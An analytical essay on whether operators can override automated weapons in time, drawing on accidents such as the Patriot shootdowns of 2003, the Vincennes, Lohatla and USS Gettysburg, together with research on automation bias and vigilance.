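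A weapon is more likely to make a first mistake if it searches for longer, and more mistakes can follow if people are slow to correct it. Harpy's long search is therefore a problem, but each Harpy can hit only one wrong target. Its users can also stop launching more, though they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

A single warhead can still kill several people. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where its software selected propane tanks as the target. The drone missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby (Staples, 2026, *The AI drone that killed on its own*, a newsletter article drawing on New York Times reporting). Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so no operator could have called off the attack.

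### The arithmetic

Scharre lists the speed of engagements, the delay before correction and the amount of ammunition among the things that determine damage potential. They fit into a simple formula:

mistaken engagements ≈ rate of engagement × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop)

The result cannot exceed the number of engagements the weapon has ammunition for. The table applies the formula to three weapons. The gun's rate of fire is that of an early Phalanx, as reported in The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. All other numbers are illustrative.

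| Weapon | Rate | Notice | Decide | Transmit | Stop | Total delay | Ammunition | Used before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gun | 50 rounds a second | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 3 s | 1,000 rounds | 150 rounds |
| Missile battery | 1 missile every 20 s | 40 s | 15 s | 3 s | 2 s | 60 s | 16 missiles | 3 missiles |
| Group of 20 loitering munitions | 1 attack every 2 min | 4 min | 2 min | 1 min | 1 min | 8 min | 20 munitions | 4 attacks |

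For the gun, the formula counts rounds, since all 150 might go into one aircraft and make up a single engagement.

An override seldom prevents the first wrong attack, because that attack is usually what alerts the operator. The main exception is a slow munition with a working camera and link, whose operator may see that it is heading for the wrong target and abort the attack. An override can also prevent later attacks. In the table, it comes in time to prevent the battery's fourth launch and the loitering munitions' fifth attack.

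In the formula, halving the firing rate reduces the loss as much as halving the delay. A battery that launches every 40 seconds instead of every 20 halves the loss, and the slower rate does not depend on the crew being alert. Ammunition matters only if it runs out before the operator steps in. Cutting the gun's supply from 1,000 rounds to 500 changes nothing, because the operator stops it at 150. But a limit of 50 rounds per burst cuts the damage by two-thirds. The gun reaches that limit in one second, before the operator notices, and if it then waits for permission, the human is in the loop for the next burst.

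A group of five loitering munitions attacks a quarter as often as a group of 20, so it makes about one wrong attack in the eight minutes. It can never make more than five, and that is the only limit left if jamming blocks the order to stop.

Such limits make a weapon less effective in combat. Phalanx fires fast because it has only seconds to hit a missile, and a ship with little ammunition may run out before a raid ends. The formula counts only wrong attacks, so it omits the correct attacks that a slower weapon fails to make.

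Real delays can be much longer than those in the table. Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, puts both launches within about a minute. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

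The first crew ejected before the missile hit. The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile leaving the ship, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The second missile missed them by about 100 feet. A very quick cease-fire order could therefore have prevented the second launch. At two missiles a minute, a five-minute delay would have allowed ten. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, so it launched only two missiles even though the cease-fire order came late.

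### The gun at Lohatla

The best-known case of a runaway gun happened on October 12, 2007, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes the accident. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns were lined up 20 metres apart to fire at ground targets. The right-hand gun jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, towards the rest of the line, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

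Whether anyone could have stopped the gun depends on how long it fired, and the accounts conflict. The published statement says "under a second". Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the minister said one-eighth of a second. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, describes an officer who tried and failed to shut the gun down while it fired hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines.

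That report also gives the gun's rate of fire as 550 rounds a minute. At that rate, 15 to 20 rounds take about two seconds, and 500 rounds take nearly a minute, or half that if each barrel fires at the full rate. The burst cannot have lasted one-eighth of a second, since that would require at least 7,200 rounds a minute. The minister's count is more believable than the newspaper's, because hundreds of explosive shells fired along a line of gun crews would probably have killed far more than nine people. Nobody would have had time to stop a burst of about two seconds, but a working shut-down control would have saved lives if the firing lasted half a minute.

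The cause is also in dispute. Early headlines blamed software, and one called the gun a robot, but Lekota said the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place, and no computer selects targets. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a board of inquiry found in January 2008 that a part connecting the hand-operated drive to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The police also ruled out software.

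Richard Young, a defence technology executive, still suspected negligence. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), he says the gun's end-stops seem to have been missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition politician later asked why the gun's static safety pins had not held it, and called on the government to release the full inquiry report. If Young is right, a simple mechanical stop would have prevented deaths that happened too fast for any operator to intervene.

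### Two Phalanx accidents

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling an Iraqi-held island. An Iraqi missile approached, and a British ship shot it down. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H*, the Missouri released chaff, radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles, and the Jarrett's Phalanx fired a quick burst at it. About four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later that afternoon, after a false alarm, when chaff had fallen between the two ships.

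In both accounts, the gun was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A supervisor could hardly have reacted before such a short burst ended, though they might have prevented a second one. The crew had a better chance to avoid the accident beforehand, by not leaving the gun free to fire toward a friendly ship.

The second accident happened during an exercise west of Hawaii on June 4, 1996. An American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target so that the Japanese destroyer Yugiri could practise with its Phalanx. The gun hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected, and the destroyer rescued them.

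Officials first suspected a mechanical fault. A Japanese investigation then blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before the ship had confirmed the aircraft's position, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The accident began with a human order, so it is weak evidence that the gun was out of control.

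How much time the officer had depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials said the target was 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, a target 2.5 miles back passes a given point about 23 seconds after the aircraft, so the officer could have waited for the aircraft to pass. A target 100 metres back passes about 0.6 seconds later, and nobody could have checked in that time which of the two the gun had locked on to. In either case, once the gun was firing 50 rounds a second at the aircraft, it was too late for an override.

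### One fault in many weapons

The damage potential of a fleet can be much greater than that of one weapon, because identical weapons run identical software and a situation that defeats one may defeat them all. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. If 100 weapons share a fault and each makes three wrong attacks before someone stops it, they make 300 wrong attacks in total.

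A fleet does less damage if its weapons fail one after another than if they all fail at once, because the first failure can warn people about the rest, provided someone passes the warning on. The Lohatla inquiry learned that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. The army had by then stopped firing all its 35 mm guns, in effect shutting down the whole fleet, but only after nine people had died.

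Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because they make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to all misjudge the same thing in the same way. This is persuasive for thousands of people, but less so for a few crews in the same place with the same equipment. During a night battle in Iraq in February 1991, an Iraqi grenade hit an American tank. Through a thermal sight, the flash may have looked like the tank firing its gun. At least one other American tank fired on it. Although a person decided on every shot, the mistake spread, and American crews then hit the four tanks that went to help.

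### Are such accidents inevitable?

According to normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, some systems will fail occasionally however much anyone tests them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads from one part to the next before people can step in. In this theory, accidents may be rare, but they will happen if the system runs for long enough.

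Perrow's best-known example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A relief valve then opened and stuck, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Even with some 2,000 alarms in the control room, most of the delay was in noticing what was wrong.

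Scharre applies the theory to the two cases in which Patriot units hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24 a battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed to correct the error, and the operator approved the shot, which killed the crew. Patriot units then stayed on standby to prevent another such mistake. Nine days later, a false missile track appeared, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and an operator brought a battery to "ready". The precaution failed because the operator did not realise, or had forgotten, that the battery, which was in automatic mode, would now fire once it was ready. The missile it fired killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

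These two mistakes made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, but they look rare beside the 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft flew. A Pentagon task force estimated that the 60 batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each observation had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a shootdown (an invented figure), two million observations would give about an 86 percent chance of at least one shootdown.

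Testing reduces the risk but can't remove it. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing can cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has over 20 million lines, would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody can test every combination of conditions that might expose the dangerous ones. An enemy will also be looking for those dangerous errors, a problem power stations don't normally face.

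Many researchers consider this view too fatalistic. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes normal accident theory and the theory of high-reliability organisations as the two main explanations of military accidents. The high-reliability school studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had surprisingly few accidents. It attributes this to constant training, people who check each other's work, and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation that looks unsafe. In the formula, these habits shorten the time to notice and the time to decide.

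The Gettysburg shootdown offers evidence for both schools. That night the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft malfunctioned, a helicopter landing reduced its radar coverage, the radar on an early-warning aircraft failed, and the watch was changing. This looks like one of Perrow's accidents. But investigators considered the shootdown preventable and blamed poor teamwork and a lack of joint training, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

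The high-reliability school is probably right that better preparation would have prevented this accident. But even a rich navy that knows how to prepare its crews did not prepare them well enough here, so a weapon that is safe only when an excellent organisation operates it will not always be safe.

Ding adds that both theories neglect how militaries acquire their systems. Militaries often leave software to contractors and give the eventual users little say, so some flaws exist long before any crew takes over. After Lohatla, a comment quoted in MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* raised a similar suspicion about hardware, that rushed funding in the 1990s might have led to shortcuts in approving the gun's upgrades. The board of inquiry recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests.

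### Human error rates

Supporters of autonomy reply that people often fail too. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), by an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, lists greater safety and reliability among the advantages of autonomy, though it also warns that risk rises with complexity. The Gulf War offers evidence of human failure. The U.S. Department of Defense counts at least eight incidents in which American tanks fired on their own side, hitting six tanks and 15 other armoured vehicles. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in that war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. The Phalanx on the Jarrett, by contrast, damaged a cabin. The comparison is unfair because the tanks fought confused battles at night and in bad weather while the Phalanx had little to do, but it does show that human approval does not always prevent friendly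 fire.

Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader, recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* approving fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009, after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to it. Two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. Ramos would still not let a machine decide whether to fire in close ground combat, where judging people's intentions matters most, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

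Error rates alone can't show whether people or machines are safer, because the damage done by each error also matters. Suppose that people make a mistake in one engagement in 1,000 and hit one wrong target each time, while a machine goes wrong once in 10,000 engagements but then makes 20 wrong attacks. Over 10,000 engagements, people hit ten wrong targets and the machine hits 20, although it fails a tenth as often. If a supervisor can stop the machine after five attacks, it hits half as many wrong targets as people do. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, since armies rarely record how many of their engagements were mistakes. Even with good numbers, a government might prefer ten mistakes spread over a year to five in one afternoon, especially during a crisis.

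## Do operators who can override a weapon do so in time?

How quickly someone notices and stops a wrong attack depends largely on the operator. The ICRC's three conditions for useful supervision are that the operator understands the situation, including the state of the weapon (situational awareness), has enough time to intervene, and has a means to do so.

Operators who meet all three conditions can still fail. They may trust the machine more than its record justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also come to feel that the machine is responsible for the attack, which the ICRC calls a moral buffer.

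Most of the evidence comes from inquiries into disasters. These inquiries rarely examine cases where an operator cancelled a mistaken attack in time, so the evidence shows how supervision fails but not how often.

### The Tornado

A missile from an American Patriot air-defence battery destroyed a British Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, killing both airmen as they descended towards their base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Scharre dates the loss to March 24, and Sharkey places this and a second Patriot shooting in 2004. The date and time here come from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an inquiry that had the aircraft's data recorder.

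The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. It was actually a Tornado aircraft beginning its descent. The computer had classified it as a missile because its flight profile fit the criteria and it did not answer an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

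The Tornado did not reply partly because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery also could not try a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

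The crew could have prevented the attack simply by withholding the launch. But their awareness was poor, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The inquiry thought that with a wider view of the airspace, they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment.

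More time would probably have helped too, because of the computer rather than the crew. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed to risk their lives, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

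### The F/A-18

On April 2, a Patriot battery that had been on standby fired at a false missile track as soon as it became ready, and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley describes the order that led the battery to fire. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its crews after the shootings.

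The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters who coordinated several batteries, said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, bringing the launchers to ready was enough to start an attack. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

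US Central Command's summary, as described in a press report in the AI Incident Database, differs from Hawley's account. In the summary, the operators were convinced that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The accounts may be compatible, since an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, and a short summary could have recorded it that way. If Hawley's version is right, the tactical director would have had to override an attack without knowing that it had begun.

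This adds to the ICRC's third condition. Even a working control, such as the standby setting, is of little use for intervening if its effect depends on another setting that the operator has lost track of.

An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

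An article in the AI Incident Database recounts that Patriot computers also showed other friendly aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles, and that the system only sometimes corrected itself. A witness in one command post described operators staring at their screens when a technical specialist from the manufacturer, Raytheon, who was not part of the crew, ran in and shouted "Don't shoot!"

### Three explanations of the Patriot shootings

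The British inquiry attributed the loss of the Tornado to several factors rather than to any one person or device. Besides the classification criteria, they included the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's isolation, identification failures on both sides, and air routes planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could therefore follow the rules and still kill two allies, which suggests that discipline alone would not have prevented the deaths.

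The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The board traced the friendly-fire incidents to three weaknesses. The encrypted identification system worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties over Iraq for every enemy missile.

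That ratio makes even excellent software hard to trust. If the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it will report about four false missiles over 41,000 sorties. With the nine real ones, crews would see 13 missile symbols, nearly a third of them false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same software would have been wrong about fewer than one symbol in 200. A crew that learns to trust the symbol during a heavy attack will therefore trust it too much when most aircraft are friendly.

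The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more control, but Hawley is less hopeful. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot defends lower airspace, where there is far more ordinary traffic, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 changed the Army's mind. The Army then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews, although Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about the problems that later appeared in Iraq.

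In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. There may officially be a human on the loop, but that person cannot tell when to intervene. Hawley also says that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, adding approval buttons would help only if operators also knew more.

Tighter control also weakened missile defence. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested against an attack.

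### When the computer was right

The USS Vincennes disaster is almost the reverse of the Patriot cases. On July 3, 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

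The captain, Will Rogers, had only a few minutes between the first reports and the decision to fire. His crew sent radio warnings and got no answer. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read their data. They were already in a fight, and intelligence reports had led them to expect Iranian fighters, so they interpreted new information to fit what they expected.

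This was confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already believes. The operators might have saved the airliner by trusting the computer's altitude readings more, but not by trusting the computer less.

The design of the ship's displays also contributed to the failure. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from smaller screens and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The tapes held the correct answer, but the frightened crew had only a few minutes to decide and needed to see it at a glance. *Machine Failing* uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to support its argument about how militaries acquire their systems.

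### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg's mistake in December 2024 was also a human decision. The cruiser's captain ordered it to fire at two returning American fighters, and the crew had a chance to refuse the first launch and another chance to prevent the second.

The crew was misinformed about the aircraft around them before either launch. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that people aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two fighters were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone reports that the identification equipment was also faulty, and that the sailors on watch did not know this.

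Neither the Tornado's crew nor the Gettysburg's crew knew that their equipment was faulty. The Tornado's had stopped sending replies, and the Gettysburg's could not reliably show a reply. Operators who do not know that a sensor is broken may take the lack of a reply as evidence of an enemy.

The strike group's legal officer noticed the mistake at 11:25 p.m. by the Navy's clock, the same minute the firing began. The officer saw friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile. Calls to cease fire followed, but people ignored or did not hear them. The captain had what investigators called "low situational awareness", and the people around him could not help him regain it.

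The investigation found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They failed to provide "forceful backup", a naval term for speaking up and insisting when a colleague is making a mistake. The investigation concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blames a lack of forceful backup.

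The finding about time deserves some of the scepticism that Hawley applied to the Army's board. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, and investigators who know which track was a fighter will find the warning signs more obvious than the crew did. The case against the second launch is still strong, because the legal officer had seen the friendly markings and someone had said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. But to stop that launch, one person would have had to connect those facts and give an order within seconds.

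The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Officials told The War Zone that the software problem behind the identification failures affected ships across the fleet.

The table applies the ICRC's conditions to the four cases.

| Case | Awareness | Time | Means of preventing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Poor: isolated battery, misleading symbol, no identification reply | About a minute | Withhold the launch |
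| F/A-18, 2003 | Poor: false track, forgotten or unknown mode | Short; the launch followed automatically | Keep launchers on standby, or abort in flight |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Correct data, which the crew misread | A few minutes | Withhold the launch |
| Gettysburg's second shot, 2024 | Someone had noticed, but the captain had not understood | About a minute | Order the ship to hold fire |

In all four cases, the operators could have prevented the attack but lacked an accurate understanding of the situation. Time was short in each, but the crew of the Vincennes had several times as long as the crew that fired on the Tornado, and still fired. Adding a stop control to a weapon is therefore easier than ensuring that its operators understand the situation well enough to use it.

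The loss of the F/A-18 is also the only one of the four incidents that clearly involved automatic fire. The crews that shot down the Tornado and the airliner, and the crew of the ship that fired at the two fighters, were in the loop and approved the attacks. A weapon that waits for approval gives the operator a chance to prevent a mistake, but an operator who accepts the computer's error, or makes a different one, will approve the attack.

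### Friendly fire in 2026

*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports new cases from the Iran war. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, and an American aircraft fired on an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. The F-16's pilot ejected safely. The military blamed "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's current term for "friendly fire", and a full investigation was still under way on December 6.

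Toropin does not say what the Kuwaiti crews saw or whether their systems were firing automatically. The three losses show that such accidents still happen, but it is not yet clear whether automation, supervision or coordination between allies was at fault. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon how its revised directive on autonomous weapons would prevent friendly fire.

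### What experiments add

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, tested people on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. In Sharkey's account, people who had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. These participants were in the loop, so the experiment suggests that requiring approval does not remove automation bias.

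In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from either a human or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew the most.

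If soldiers behave the same way, a brief introduction to a new system could make them worse supervisors than no introduction, because they may gain confidence without learning when the system fails. But soldiers may behave differently, since the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and none of them believed that a missile was about to hit them. Patriot crews also had far more training than a survey respondent could have, yet they still over-trusted their equipment, perhaps because they were trained to trust it.

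People also get worse at noticing rare signals during a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this because radar operators were missing submarines. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

A supervisor of an automatic weapon has a similar task but may wait weeks for the important event. Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air-defence branch, described the job to researchers as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Vane worried about a lack of vigilance among Patriot crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation".

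Even an alert person needs time to take over. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had an automated car ask 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. The quickest took about two seconds and the slowest about 26. If reaction times with weapons varied as widely, a supervisor with 20 seconds to veto an attack would sometimes be too late. Unlike many weapon operators, the drivers were also told when to act and already knew what to do.

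Hawley describes how automation can lengthen this delay. Operators who no longer do a task themselves are slower to notice a problem and to respond correctly. Over months, they also lose the skill they would need. During Vane's minute of panic, the crew was mostly trying to work out what was going on before they could decide anything.

An operator can also take over too soon. The ICRC points out that a sudden switch from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not understand the aircraft's state. Similarly, a weapon crew might turn off an automatic defence during a real attack because one track looks wrong, and then be unable to handle the rest by hand.

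### Is a short veto real control?

Sharkey argues that a brief chance to veto an attack is not enough. If a weapon attacks unless someone stops it within a short time, the operator has to rely on fast, automatic thinking. An operator thinking this way settles on one interpretation, suppresses doubt, favours whatever the computer has suggested, and ignores evidence that is not on the screen. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a fighter, when a wider view would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. A veto also reverses the burden of proof. The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, but with a veto, the attack goes ahead if the operator is too unsure to stop it.

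The two Patriot shootings that Sharkey uses as an example fit the argument only in part. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the launch rather than failing to veto it, and time pressure and trust in the computer still led them to the wrong decision. The F/A-18 case fits better because the weapon fired automatically, but the tactical director's main problem was not knowing that the order would start an attack. A longer countdown would have helped only if it had come with a clear warning that the weapon was about to fire.

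The Vincennes case is harder for the argument to explain, because the crew had minutes, were not operating under a veto, and still ignored evidence on their own screens. But it also supports Sharkey's account of the psychology, because the crew built a coherent story out of fragments and stopped looking for alternatives. Stress seems able to produce the same kind of thinking even when there is time to think more carefully.

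An operator's veto is probably more useful if the operator has evidence other than the computer's conclusion. An operator who sees only a missile symbol on the screen can do little to check it, even with five minutes. One who can see a camera image, ask another unit or check a list of returning aircraft may be able to catch a mistake in 20 seconds. The crew that fired on the Tornado had, in principle, plenty of reasons to suspect a false alarm, but they had almost no way to check for one.

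Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the standard example of a person who had evidence against a computer's warning. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, describes how in 1983 he declined to report a missile warning as an American attack, although the computers had rated it highly reliable. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly have begun with only a handful of missiles. Petrov had minutes to decide and could not inspect the satellites, but he knew something about nuclear strategy that the computer did not take into account.

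The ICRC proposes that designers guarantee an alert and enough time for a person to intervene or authorise an attack before the weapon starts it. This would address the F/A-18 case and any countdown that is too short to use. Active protection systems with less than a second to save a vehicle could not comply, so the rule would have to exempt them or would in effect ban them. Loitering munitions can usually circle for another minute, so the delay would matter much less for them.

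### Better screens and better crews

Some defenders of supervised weapons accept that operators perform badly but say that armies have not tried hard enough to help them. These defenders have a good case, because past failures involved problems that an organisation can correct. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software, the Vincennes crew's displays hid the aircraft's climb, and nobody told the Gettysburg's watch that its identification equipment was broken.

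Hawley gives three requirements for using automated weapons prudently. Users have to accept that the system is fallible and learn from experience when to trust it. They need long, practical training on difficult cases, not drills that repeat a procedure until they can pass a test. Armies should also change how they develop such systems, because the usual process fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through testing to use in the field.

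The Army improved its training after 2003. Trainees now practise situations like those in Iraq and learn to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still left their posts before they became proficient, and that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. Crews may have improved since then, but the Gettysburg shootdown suggests that the Navy, at least, had not solved similar problems by 2024.

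Training also has a limit that more money may not remove, because operators matter most in situations that nobody foresaw, and instructors cannot rehearse those directly. Hawley notes that routine simulator sessions do not always build the skills needed in extreme situations. Varied and difficult exercises should still help, because they at least teach crews that the computer can be wrong.

### Limits set in advance

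Commanders can depend less on the operator's last-minute judgment by deciding more beforehand. The British inquiry thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With such criteria, the computer might never have shown the Tornado as a missile. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, routes that aircraft can take home without air defences firing at them.

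These measures work even when the operator is tired, badly trained or out of contact. But they depend on planners' predictions. A narrow description of Iraqi missiles would miss a new type, and an enemy who learned where the return corridors were could send missiles along them. The measures also depend on other people following the plan. The Tornado kept to the published speed and height for its return, but the people who wrote those procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were.

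When an operator has only a short time to veto an attack, such limits probably help more than a few extra seconds would, because they reduce the number of wrong targets that reach the operator. The operator can then give each alarm more attention, although rarer alarms may also make it harder to stay vigilant.

### When people wrongly overrule the machine

Overriding a correct automated decision can cause a disaster. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system on a Russian airliner instructed its pilots to climb, while an air traffic controller, who had not seen that instruction, told them to descend. The pilots followed the controller, but the other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed. The two collided, killing 71 people.

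Too much restraint can endanger a warship. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not fired at the aircraft, and the ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode. The Vincennes sailed in the same waters the following year, and its officers knew what could happen to a crew that waited too long.

Hawley criticizes Patriot, but he also warns against operators trusting automation too little and accepts that defending against a saturation attack requires a high degree of automation.

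In a hypothetical case, a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are wrong. Its supervisor stops six of the wrong ones but also mistakenly cancels 2 percent of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. In a campaign of planned strikes, the supervisor probably does more good than harm, because the attacker can often return to the 20 missed targets later. On a ship under missile attack, the same error rate puts the crew in more danger, because any of the 20 missiles left unengaged might sink the ship.

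The rate of mistaken cancellations also depends on what armies punish. Jensen and Sharp expect people to doubt their own judgment and hesitate before overriding a machine that is usually right, and to hesitate more as the machine improves. They want armies to encourage intervention when circumstances call for it. But they also say that someone whose unjustified override makes matters worse should bear responsibility, unless the override was reasonable at the time.

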